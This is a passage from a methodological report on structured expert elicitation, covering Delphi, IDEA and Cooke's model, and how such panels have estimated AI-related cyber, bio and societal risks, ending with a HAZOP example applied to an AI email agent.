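4. The experts read the counterarguments and answer for the last time. The median of these answers is the group's estimate.

The organisers keep the answers anonymous and control what passes between the experts, which filters out irrelevant discussion. A formula combines the experts' answers into the group's answer, so the experts do not have to agree, and the answer of someone who dissents to the end still counts.

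Lorenz and Fritz estimate that a typical three-round study takes three to four months and that each expert may charge several hundred dollars an hour.

### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a modified Delphi method. It grew out of requests from the Australian government for better judgements about biosecurity. It differs from the classic Delphi method mainly by having the experts talk to each other between two rounds of private estimates.

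Hemming and colleagues recommend 10 to 20 participants, chosen for variety, although they cite research in which groups gained little from having more than 6 to 12 members. Preparation takes two weeks to four months, and the elicitation takes another two to six weeks.

**Investigate.** The experts check that they understand each question, look up whatever evidence they like and answer privately. They may consult anyone except the other participants. Each question about a quantity has four parts:

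1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50 to 100 per cent, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

Experts give the limits before the best guess because those who start with a best guess tend to anchor on it and put the limits too close. Asking for "plausible" limits discourages useless ones, such as zero and infinity. To reduce anchoring further, Hemming and colleagues advise organisers to hold back background data until the experts have given their first estimates. Experts skip the fourth part when estimating the probability of a single event, since few people can say how confident they are in a probability.

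In the **Discuss** step, an analyst plots the experts' answers on one graph under codenames, and a facilitator asks what could make the true value very high or very low. The experts compare evidence and sort out different readings of the question, but they do not try to reach a consensus.

**Estimate.** Everyone answers again in private.

**Aggregate.** The analyst combines the second answers. Since one expert may have given a range with 60 per cent confidence and another with 90, the analyst first converts all the ranges to a common level:

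new lower limit = B − (B − L) × S ÷ C

new upper limit = B + (U − B) × S ÷ C

L, U and B are the expert's lowest value, highest value and best guess, C is the expert's stated confidence, and S is the common confidence level, usually 80 or 90 per cent. The group's estimate is then the simple average of the best guesses, and its range runs from the average lower limit to the average upper limit.

Hemming and colleagues illustrate the protocol with a question about the density of crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral, at one site on the Great Barrier Reef. In the first round, every expert but one estimated 0.50 or less. The remaining estimate was high enough to raise the average to 10.16. After the discussion, three experts revised their answers and the average fell to 0.32. The true value was 0.14. The example shows how discussion can reduce the effect of an outlier, but it slightly overstates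 the benefit, because the median of the first-round answers was already 0.50 or less.

### Cooke's classical model

Simple averaging gives the best and worst judges equal weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, published an alternative in 1991. In his classical model, experts also answer test questions whose answers the analyst knows but they do not, and the estimates of those who do better get more weight.

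For every question, each expert gives three numbers: one that the true value has a 5 per cent chance of falling below, one with a 50 per cent chance and one with a 95 per cent chance. These divide the possible values into four bands. If the expert is well calibrated, 5 per cent of the true answers should fall in the bottom band, 45 per cent in each of the two middle bands and 5 per cent in the top one. The analyst counts where they actually fell and computes

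D = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ ÷ pᵢ)

where N is the number of test questions, sᵢ is the share of true answers that fell in band i, and pᵢ is the share that should have. An empty band adds nothing to the sum. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by bad luck, which the analyst reads from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. It runs from near 0 (very poor) to 1.

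An expert could protect that score by giving enormous ranges, so the model also rewards narrow ones:

information = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ ÷ rᵢ), averaged over the test questions

where rᵢ is the share of the whole range under consideration that lies in the expert's band i. An expert who spreads the bands evenly over everything possible scores zero. The weight is the product of the two scores:

weight = calibration × information

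Analysts usually set an expert's weight to zero if their calibration score falls below a chosen cut-off, then scale the remaining weights to add up to 1. One expert's calibration score can be hundreds of times another's, while information scores rarely differ more than a few-fold, so experts can't make up for bad calibration by giving precise estimates.

### Three experts and one question

In this invented example, a bank asks three experts how many of its next 1,000 fraud reports will involve a cloned voice. The last column converts each expert's range to 90 per cent confidence.

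| Expert | Lowest | Best guess | Highest | Confidence | Range at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | 40 | 80 | 60% | 10 to 100 |
| Ben | 140 | 150 | 160 | 90% | 140 to 160 |
| Chloe | 20 | 30 | 55 | 75% | 18 to 60 |

Ana's upper limit, for instance, becomes 40 + (80 − 40) × 90 ÷ 60 = 100. With equal weights, the group's best guess is (40 + 150 + 30) ÷ 3, or about 73, and the averaged range is 56 to 107.

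The bank also gives the experts ten test questions about fraud in past years.

| Expert | True answers in each band, bottom to top | Calibration | Information | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.6 | 51% |
| Ben | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.4 | 1% |
| Chloe | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 0.31 | 1.0 | 48% |

Ben's ranges were by far the narrowest, but six of the ten true answers fell outside them when he should have expected one. His D is about 15, and a well-calibrated expert would do that badly only about twice in 1,000 tests. His opinion almost disappears, and the weighted best guess falls from 73 to about 36. (Cooke's full model averages the experts' whole probability distributions. Averaging only the best guesses keeps the arithmetic short.)

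The test gives the bank a good reason to distrust Ben's ranges when it chooses which answer to use, but ten questions are not many. If four true answers had fallen outside his ranges instead of six, two below and two above, his calibration score would have been about 0.10, his share of the weight about 27 per cent, and the group's best guess about 67. Ben could also be wrong about past fraud but right about next year's, perhaps because he alone has seen what the new voice models can do.

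The equal-weight range, 56 to 107, has a different fault, which is that it contains none of the three experts' best guesses. Two experts expect a small number and one expects a large one, so the average falls between them. Averaging the full distributions would have shown both possibilities.

### Tests of accuracy

Dalkey ran his experiments in 1968, mostly with students from the University of California, Los Angeles. He asked them for almanac figures they would not know, such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. On 220 questions, he compared the group's median answer before and after its members saw the median and quartiles of the first answers. The median became more accurate on 89 questions, less accurate on 51 and stayed the same on 80.

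The estimates improved even though the students had received no new facts. Dalkey found that students who kept their first answer tended to have been closer to the truth than those who changed theirs. When the less accurate students moved towards the middle, they moved the group's answer closer to the truth. This explained only part of the improvement.

In a separate comparison, groups that used questionnaires were more accurate than groups that met face to face on 13 questions and less accurate on 7, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Dalkey concluded from this and other experiments that discussion more often than not makes a group's estimate worse.

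Rowe and Wright, in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, reviewed the studies available by 1999. Delphi groups outperformed the simple average of judgments from people who never interacted in 12 studies, did worse in 2 and tied in 2. Against ordinary discussion groups, they won 5, lost 1 and tied 2. The evidence that Delphi beats an ordinary meeting is weaker than Delphi's reputation suggests. If the method made no difference, a split at least as lopsided as 12 to 2 would occur about once in 77 times, but one at least as lopsided as 5 to 1 would occur more than once in five.

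Rowe and Wright also found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures, so using some structure may matter more than using Delphi in particular. They warn that the typical laboratory version differs in important ways from the original idea. Sackman (1974) argued in another RAND report, *Delphi Assessment*, that nobody should use Delphi until experiments had shown it to be scientifically tenable. The later studies provide some of that evidence, though many of them tested a simpler procedure than the one practitioners use.

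Dalkey's view of discussion seems to conflict with the IDEA protocol, which is built around a group discussion. Hemming and colleagues cite research in which adding a single discussion to a standard Delphi process made answers more accurate. This result may be compatible with Dalkey's, because his students had only general knowledge to exchange and the face-to-face groups in his first comparison had to seek a consensus. Experts who have read different evidence have more to tell each other, and under IDEA they then answer again in private.

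Researchers tested the full protocol in a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency launched in 2011. The results supported using varied groups and discussion, and people's earlier performance on similar questions helped to identify the most valuable experts. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) describes a later test in which 76 people in eight groups estimated 14 future measurements on the Great Barrier Reef. The pooled estimates were almost always better than the individual ones, and the second round improved on the first. People who helped to develop the protocol ran these tests, but they scored the answers against facts that nobody knew when the participants answered.

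*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) provides the best evidence for performance weights. In most classical-model studies, the true answers to the real questions never become known, so Colson and Cooke used the test questions instead. For each of 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, they calculated the experts' weights from 80 per cent of the test questions and checked the combined estimates on the rest. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 26 of the 33, on a measure that multiplies calibration by information.

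However, performance weights did better on only one of the two parts of that score, giving much narrower ranges but slightly worse calibration than equal weights. An analyst who is mainly worried that the true value will fall outside the stated range could therefore reasonably choose equal weights.

Colson and Cooke's work is also evidence against the IDEA protocol's usual method of combining answers, which is to average the limits of experts' ranges. Hemming and colleagues acknowledge that, on data from 73 elicitation studies, this method performed poorly compared with averaging fitted distributions. They still recommend it for now because it is quick and participants understand it.

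### Why the evidence transfers imperfectly to new AI risks

All these tests used questions with answers that somebody could look up or wait for. Performance weighting in particular needs test questions close to the real one, and few exist for new AI risks. An analyst could ask about past benchmark scores or the number of reported deepfake frauds, but nobody has shown that experts who do well on those questions are also good at estimating the chance that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. There is little data on harm that AI systems have actually caused, as Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) note in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, so analysts have little to base better test questions on.

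The events that worry people most are also rare. Suppose one expert gives a disaster a 1 per cent chance each year and another gives it 5 per cent. The first estimate implies about a 90 per cent chance of ten years without a disaster, and the second about 60 per cent. Ten such years would therefore favour the first expert by only about 3 to 2, and by then the models in question will have long been replaced. Many risk estimates are also conditional. Lorenz and Fritz give the example of the probability that an attacker with certain abilities succeeds against a certain defended target. One real attack, whether it succeeds or fails, is compatible with a wide range of such probabilities.

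When an answer cannot be checked, agreement among experts is poor evidence that it is right. In Dalkey's data, the correlation between the spread of a group's first-round answers and the error of its median was only 0.26. After feedback, the answers converged much faster than they became accurate, and Dalkey concluded that they had converged too much. The published median influenced people's answers more strongly than the truth did. The seven bomb experts' estimates ended up far closer together than they began, but that alone does not show that they became more accurate. On questions about AI, agreement is probably even weaker evidence, since experts who read the same few papers and use the same few models may start with the same mistake.

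Defenders of structured elicitation concede much of this. Hemming and colleagues state that a protocol does not guarantee accurate estimates, and that usually nobody can check the estimates of the experts who are most needed. They reply that the alternative is informal expert judgement, which has the same biases but makes them harder to detect. A developer that releases a model without asking a panel still relies on somebody's estimate that the risk is small enough, but nobody has written down the number, the range or the reasons.

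*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), a pilot study of cyber risk, gives a small example in support of structured methods. The organisers discovered that two of their experts had misread the question, and removed their answers. At an ordinary meeting, the misreading would probably have gone unnoticed.

This reply seems right as a comparison between two ways of using experts, but it gives no reason to trust the second digit of the result. Dalkey himself observed that systematic procedures lend the outcome "an air of objectivity" that may or may not be spurious. A panel's estimate of 4 per cent looks more like a measurement than a manager's hunch, even when the panel had little more evidence. Hemming and colleagues advise publishing every expert's range beside the average, which helps readers remember how little evidence the panel may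 have had.

### Naming risks and rating them

Experts in these procedures mostly assess risks that someone has already identified. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, strongly recommend the Delphi method to AI developers, but they class it as a technique for risk analysis rather than risk identification because it is used to estimate how likely something is.

Organisers can use a panel to identify risks if they begin with an open round, in which they ask each expert, alone, what could go wrong and how. They merge the answers into a list, circulate it and ask what is missing before anyone scores the risks. A panel that starts with a fixed list can reveal that a listed risk is bigger than people thought, or that two experts understand it differently, but its members cannot add a missing risk, except perhaps in a box marked "other". A fixed list can also anchor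 the experts' thinking. Someone who has just read twenty risks about misuse will probably think of another risk about misuse.

Unusual answers need different treatment depending on whether experts are estimating a number or naming risks. An estimate far from the rest is often a mistake, as with the starfish, and averaging over many people reduces the effect of such mistakes. But a risk that only one person names may be the only one the organisers did not already know about. They will lose it if they keep only the risks that several experts mention, so they would do better to carry every intelligible item into the second round and let the person who submitted it give reasons.

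The experiments on accuracy tested numerical estimates, so they do not show whether a panel that estimates well also notices risks that others miss. Organisers could roughly estimate how many risks remain unnamed by using a method that ecologists use to count fish. They would ask two panels to list risks separately and then compare the lists. If each panel names 30 risks and 20 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 30 × 30 ÷ 20 = 45. The panels have named 40 between them, so about five remain unnamed. The estimate assumes that the panels work independently and that every risk is equally easy to think of. Neither assumption will be quite true, and if both panels tend to overlook the same risks, the real number of unnamed risks will be higher. Organisers can make the panels more independent by recruiting the second from different professions and countries, and by not showing it the first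 panel's list.

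## What experts have estimated about AI risks

Researchers have used structured elicitation on AI risks in two main ways. Some ask a large panel to compare many risks, and others ask a small panel to estimate each step of one kind of harm. All the studies below began with risks that somebody had already named, so they are mostly evidence of how experts judge the size of those risks. They are much weaker evidence of whether a panel would notice a new risk.

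### A Delphi study of 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries. Researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland ran the study between September and November 2025, using 24 risks from the AI Risk Repository, MIT's database of published risk lists.

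The team emailed people from its own database, asked participants to suggest colleagues, approached professional networks and opened a public form for self-nominations. It could track responses only for the first two routes, where 163 of the 826 people invited (20 per cent) completed the survey. That suggests about 109 of the 272 participants came through the networks or the form. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant role or three substantive research contributions. Of the 272, 214 (79 per cent) finished all three rounds.

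Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number eligible to rate each one ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that might occur within five years. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, three of which appear here.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democracy |
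|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
| Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

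This scale has no category for a loss of $50 billion. The threshold for a catastrophic loss was originally $10 billion, but experts who tried out the survey pointed out that some AI-related losses already exceeded it. The team raised the threshold and accepted the gap this left in the scale.

Experts made every estimate twice, once for each of two scenarios. In the "business as usual" scenario, companies and governments add no further safeguards specific to AI. In the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The team deliberately kept the description of the second scenario short, so experts may have imagined quite different policies.

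These are the five risks with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

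"Dangerous capabilities" are AI abilities that could cause mass harm through misuse or accident, such as deceiving people or designing weapons. "Competitive dynamics" means that companies or states race one another and release unsafe systems.

Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. With mitigations, five stayed above 10 per cent: three of the risks in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. None fell below 5 per cent. The scores of the first- and fifth-ranked risks differ by only 0.05 points on a five-point scale, so the order of the top five means little.

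The panel also rated users and the public as the most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility for acting to governments, regulators, standards bodies and the developers of general-purpose models.

### How to read a 21.5 per cent chance of catastrophe

Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as averages that "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". A headline finding on the project's public page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, is that 18 of the 24 risks "carry" at least a 10 per cent probability of catastrophic outcomes. That wording could be mistaken for a measured frequency, although the next sentence attributes the figure to experts.

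An average can also hide disagreement. A figure of 20 per cent could mean that a fifth of the panel said 80 per cent and everyone else said 5 per cent. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, most of all for risks without a historical record, such as dangerous capabilities. The data are public, so others can check how much each average depends on a few very high answers.

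The figures also do not give an overall chance of disaster. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 per cent. If they all described the same few disasters, the chance might be little more than the largest single figure, 21.5 per cent. The team did not ask for this joint probability. It expects catastrophes to be correlated and warns readers not to infer that at least one is likely.

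One panellist raised the more basic question of whether "harm" meant all the harm that involves AI or only the difference from a world without it. The panellist's example was a statistical formula for kidney function that is less accurate for some groups of patients, who may miss out on transplants as a result. If the realistic alternative is an expensive blood test that the same patients would not get, it isn't obvious how much of the harm to blame on the formula. Experts who agreed on all the facts could therefore still give different percentages, depending on which meaning of "harm" they used.

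Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower estimates, but for much larger disasters. Saeri and colleagues cite tournament estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030, with a typical threshold of 800 million deaths. The Delphi study's threshold was a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, roughly what Hurricane Katrina cost. Its estimate of 21.5 per cent is about sixty times the highest tournament estimate, and these studies don't show how much of that difference comes from the definitions and how much from real disagreement. Saeri and colleagues also say that their results match those of forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, but that is a loose standard, under which 20 per cent and 2 per cent would match.

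### Overreliance and the limits of the scale

Each of the 272 experts also saw the whole list of risks and chose up to three that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 per cent of experts, and power centralisation came second. Both also ranked near the top for severity. Overreliance and unsafe use, which includes emotional dependence on AI and misplaced trust in it, ranked 8th among the top concerns but only 20th for severity.

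Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside an expert's own field may be more salient, or that experts may care about things the severity scale doesn't fully capture. The second explanation seems especially plausible for a chronic risk such as overreliance. The scale's ten kinds of harm include property damage, toxic content and loss of privacy, but none covers losing a skill or becoming lonely. An expert who expects millions of people to become slightly worse at thinking for themselves would have trouble deciding which kind of harm that is. A developer that set its priorities from the severity ranking alone would put overreliance near the bottom.

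The same thing happened more visibly with the welfare of AI systems, which was on the list although the scale had no column for harm to an AI system. Experts' comments showed that they did not know how to rate it, and the team left it out of the main charts. The team warns readers not to take the low scores as a judgement that the risk is unimportant.

The study did not add any risks to its starting list of 24. Experts could comment on anything, but the published procedure has no step in which an expert could propose a new risk and have the others rate it. One expert asked for a new category for people such as loan applicants rejected because of a bank's biased model, though the existing category of "affected stakeholders" arguably covers them.

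### From a benchmark task to an attacker's chances

Developers usually publish how well a model does on tests, but readers can't tell from a test score how much harm to expect. SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, asks experts to estimate that harm from the scores. It deals with the question about kidney patients by always comparing an attacker who has the model with one who does not.

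Murray and colleagues first tried this in a two-hour online workshop. They imagined a criminal group that sends tailored emails to a large American company, gets into its systems, installs malware and steals data or money. The experts estimated the chance that the group would succeed at one step, developing and deploying the malware. Professional forecasters in another study had put that chance at 25 per cent if the group had no help from a language model.

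The experts' evidence came from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. Cybench lists how long the fastest human team took to solve each puzzle, a rough measure of difficulty. The organisers chose five puzzles, with times ranging from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each, the experts assumed that it was the hardest puzzle a model could solve, and estimated the criminals' chance of success with that model's help. They then discussed and revised their answers.

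Suppose the hardest puzzle a model can solve is the one that took people 42 minutes. An expert might reason that the model could find a weakness in a small program but could not hide malware from a company's security software, and raise the estimate from 25 to 35 per cent. If the model could also solve the puzzle that took five and a half hours, which requires getting past a strict web filter, the expert might raise it to 60 per cent.

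The experts estimated a 30 to 35 per cent chance of success with the models available at the time, and 40 to 65 per cent with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. The second range is wide mainly because the organisers had divided the experts into two groups, whose estimates diverged. For the 42-minute puzzle, final estimates ranged from 35 to 45 per cent in one group, averaging about 42 per cent, and from 27 to 28 per cent in the other.

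The first group thought that many criminals have limited technical skill, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a great deal. The second thought that success at puzzles is a poor guide to real malware development, which is much messier. If the organisers had run only the second group, they would have seen close agreement on a low number and no sign that equally qualified people disagreed. Splitting a panel in two takes almost no extra work, and here it revealed more about the uncertainty than the individual answers did.

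These results are fragile. Of 20 people invited, 11 accepted, and only about five estimates remained for the harder puzzles. Some participants said that seeing the puzzles in order of difficulty made them feel they should raise their answer each time. The experts also interpreted "can solve" differently, since it could mean that a model succeeds once in many attempts or every time.

The workshop could not have revealed a new risk, because the attack and the step were both fixed in advance. It exposed a disagreement about evidence that more puzzles would not settle. Murray and colleagues instead recommend uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a realistic task when they have the model.

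### From the number of attackers to expected damage

In December 2025 SaferAI extended the method to whole attacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, describe nine models, which range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each has the same basic form:

expected damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

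The chance that an attack succeeds is itself the product of the chances of completing each of its steps, such as getting into a network and moving through it. Experts estimate the chance of completing each step assuming the attacker has completed the one before.

One of the nine models concerns organised criminal groups of about ten people who attack small and medium-sized companies, steal their data, encrypt the originals and demand a ransom. The team estimates that ten such groups exist, with a plausible range from 1 to 40. It starts from about 700 criminal affiliates, who carry out attacks with ransomware that others supply, and assumes that 200 of these are organised groups. It also assumes that 40 per cent of the groups attack companies of this size, that 40 per cent of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29 per cent of those get in through a software flaw. That leaves about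 nine groups, which the team rounds to ten. It estimates that each group makes 200 attempts a year, with a range from 75 to 500.

In the following chain, those two central estimates come from Murray and colleagues. Every other figure is invented.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI (all invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 (Murray and colleagues) | 12 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 (Murray and colleagues) | 240 |
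| Chance of getting into the network | 30% (invented) | 40% |
| Chance of then taking control of it | 50% (invented) | 55% |
| Chance of then stealing and encrypting the data | 60% (invented) | 60% |
| Damage per successful attack | $500,000 (invented) | $550,000 |
| **Expected damage per year** | **$90 million** | **about $209 million** |

Without AI, the groups make 2,000 attempts. The chance that all three steps succeed is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 9 per cent, so 180 attacks succeed and cause $90 million of damage. With AI, the groups make 2,880 attempts, 13.2 per cent succeed, and the damage more than doubles, although no single input rises by more than a third. The main reason to model the whole chain is that a developer who looked at each small improvement separately might reasonably dismiss them all.

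Errors multiply in the same way. If there is only one such criminal group, the damage without AI falls to $9 million, and if there are 40 it rises to $360 million. Murray and colleagues therefore ask experts for ranges as well as best guesses. A computer picks an expert, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times produces a spread of possible damage. Its average can be well above the product of the best guesses, because the number of groups could be 30 higher than the best guess but cannot be more than 10 lower.

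The team used the benchmarks Cybench and BountyBench as evidence. BountyBench is a set of 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. The team invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the effect of AI, and nine agreed. The ransomware model alone required up to 50 estimates from each expert per round, so language models instead of human experts estimated the effect of AI in the other eight risk models.

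In seven of the nine models, the AI systems available in late 2025 increased the expected damage. In the other two, which cover espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies, they reduced it. One reason was that the simulated experts expected AI tools to hinder skilled attackers. Another was that their ranges were narrower and more symmetrical than the original estimates, which lowered the average even where they saw little change. At least part of the reduction is therefore an artefact of the method. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers and offer them as a starting point for criticism.

 

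Critics can dispute the $90 million figure more precisely than the phrase "significant risk", because anyone who thinks the figure is far too high has to say which factor is wrong, and others can then look for evidence about that factor.

The method is poorly suited to finding new kinds of attack. The team favoured scenarios that were already common and removed those it considered unrealistic. For an attack that nobody has ever tried, the number of attackers without AI is zero, so applying a percentage increase still gives zero. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that entirely new threats would need a different approach. In their general account of the method, they also do not claim that it works for diffuse harms that build up over time, such as labour market disruption.

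### Forecasts of AI and epidemics

Experts have less data for estimating the risk of biological attacks than of cyberattacks, because biological attacks have hardly ever happened. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation that studies forecasting, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. It published the results in 2025 as *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*.

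The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent a year. The institute then asked how this would change if AI models reached certain levels of ability, such as matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory problem-solving test. The median estimate rose to 1.5 per cent. It fell back to 0.4 per cent when the experts also assumed safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material.

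Part of one forecast can now be checked. Most of the experts expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, did so on the same test, more than five years early.

The experts gave the 1.5 per cent figure when they expected the test to be very hard for AI, so it is not necessarily their estimate of the risk now. Some of them might now decide that the test was less demanding than it looked, and others that AI is more dangerous than they thought. Their mistake was also about how fast AI would improve, and a biologist who judges that poorly may still be a good judge of how hard it is to grow a virus. The epidemic estimates remain almost untested, because a year without such an epidemic is very likely under any of them.

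This study also began with a named outcome, and the experts estimated its probability under different conditions. They did not look for other ways AI might cause biological harm.

### Language models in place of experts

Nine of the 43 experts asked agreed to help with one model of cyber risk, which explains why researchers want to use software for the remaining estimates. Murray and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, descriptions of five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds. It took the role of each specialist in turn, worked through the benchmark task and the step of the attack, and then gave an estimate and a range. One human expert checked all the results for implausible values.

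The ransomware model allows a direct comparison, because both people and simulated experts estimated it:

- On probabilities, the simulated experts were close to the people, with an average difference of 6 per cent and never more than 15.
- On quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, they were sometimes as much as 70 per cent lower. In the total damage, the people's estimated increase could be more than ten times as large.
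- They disagreed with one another less than the people did, and their uncertainty did not grow in the same way as the imagined AI became more capable.
- They sometimes estimated less uplift from a more capable model than from a weaker one, although the more capable model could do everything the weaker one could.

The human experts also made strange mistakes. One gave an estimate that was a third of the figure for attackers without AI, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. Nobody knows the true values, so the simulated experts may be too cautious, or the human experts too alarmed.

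The low disagreement is more worrying, because the value of a panel depends on its members making different mistakes. If each estimate has an error with variance v, and the errors of any two panellists have a correlation of ρ, then for n panellists

variance of the average = v × (ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

Averaging the estimates of five independent experts reduces the variance by 80 per cent. Averaging those of five personas of the same model reduces it by only 16 per cent if their correlation is 0.8, an invented but not unreasonable figure, and adding more personas would barely help. A second round usually improves people's estimates, but it did not noticeably improve the simulated ones, perhaps because the personas already had nearly the same information.

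Lorenz and Fritz make a more optimistic case in *Scalable Delphi*. They also gave a language model several expert personas, but had the personas read one another's reasons and revise their answers. Since the true risks are unknown, they tested whether the simulated panel met conditions that any good panel should meet. It had to predict measured results on cybersecurity benchmarks, improve its estimates when given more evidence, and agree with panels of people. It did well on all three.

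Meeting those conditions is necessary but not enough. Predictions of how a model will score on a benchmark are easier to check than predictions of what a criminal will do with the model, and probably easier to make. Agreement with human panels is reassuring only if the human panels were right. The results support using simulated panels for a first draft, so that the few experts available can spend their time on the factors where the answers matter most. In both projects the language models estimated quantities that people had chosen, so neither project is evidence that a simulated panel would identify a risk the organisers had missed.

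### How the choice of panel shapes the answers

Different kinds of expert can give very different answers to the same question. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3 per cent, while the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4 per cent. Most of that gap remained even though participants had months to exchange arguments.

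Either group could be biased. People who believe that AI is dangerous are more likely to choose a career in AI risk, so a panel of them will probably give high estimates whatever the evidence. But superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a year or two, and their habit of expecting little to change may make their forecasts less accurate when a technology is moving fast. The virology test is a small reason not to assume that the more cautious forecast about AI is the better one.

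Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their panel may be biased towards concern. Experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than those who ignore it, and each rated the risks they had chosen to specialise in. Of the participants who gave a region, 79 per cent were in Europe or North America, and only two were in Africa. Nine worked for a leading AI company, and they may be the least neutral people on the panel but may also have seen models and incidents that nobody else has.

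A larger panel would narrow the margins of error, which are wide, partly because only some of the experts rated each risk. For power centralisation, the 95 per cent interval runs from 12.1 to 24.8 per cent. But if the people who declined to take part would have given lower estimates, a panel ten times the size would have the same bias. Asking a small sample of them for a few quick estimates, and comparing those with the panel's, would help more.

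The choice of participants probably matters more for noticing risks than for rating them. Participants in the MIT study needed experience or publications in AI risk. A teacher who has watched pupils stop checking their own work, or a nurse who has seen colleagues defer to a faulty alert, would usually not qualify. They might be poor at estimating the chance of a catastrophe by 2030, but they could be the first to describe a harm missing from the list. Organisers could invite them to an opening round that only collects risks, and leave the probability estimates to people with more practice at making them.

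## Hazard analysis workshops

The experts in the AI studies above judged risks that someone had already listed. Engineers who design chemical plants and aircraft often have to list the risks themselves, before anyone has operated the plant or flown the aircraft. They gather a few people who know the design, describe it in a diagram or a list of steps, and go through each part with a fixed set of questions about how it could cause harm.

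In 2023, Koessler and Schuett asked which of these methods AI companies could borrow. They collected more than 100 techniques from an international standard and from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, then selected ten. The ten include the fishbone diagram, which they recommended, and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which they suggested for complex problems once a company had tried a simpler method.

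Koessler and Schuett left many traditional methods out of their list of ten, including the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), the structured what-if technique and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). Engineers had developed these methods to assess hardware, and Koessler and Schuett expected hardware to matter little in an AI catastrophe. But they advised companies to reconsider the methods if one AI system ever had to keep another in check. Developers now use AI models to review code that other models write, so the older methods are worth considering.

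### Four older methods

Suppose a company that installs and repairs gas boilers lets an AI agent handle its customer email. The agent reads messages, checks the customer records and the engineers' calendar, and sends replies without asking anyone. One Monday the company has to recall a boiler model, and a manager tells the agent to email all 5,000 owners that day.

**HAZOP** comes from the chemical industry. The team divides a process into sections and writes down what the designers intend to happen in each. It then combines that intention with a list of guidewords, each of which suggests a way to depart from it. In a chemical plant, "reverse" applied to the flow in a pipe makes the team ask what would happen if the liquid ran backwards. For each departure that could really happen, the team records the causes, the consequences, the existing safeguards and anything that somebody should fix.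 The guidewords also work on the recall:

| Guideword | Departure from "email the recall notice to all 5,000 owners on Monday" |
|---|---|
| No | Nobody gets the notice |
| More | Owners get it 20 times and mark it as spam |
| Less | Only some of the owners get it |
| As well as | Owners of safe boilers get it too, and turn off their heating in January |
| Part of | The notice arrives without the instructions for shutting off the gas |
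| Reverse | The agent tells owners that their boiler is not affected |
| Other than | Owners get an advertisement for a service contract |
| Late | The notice arrives after a freezing weekend |

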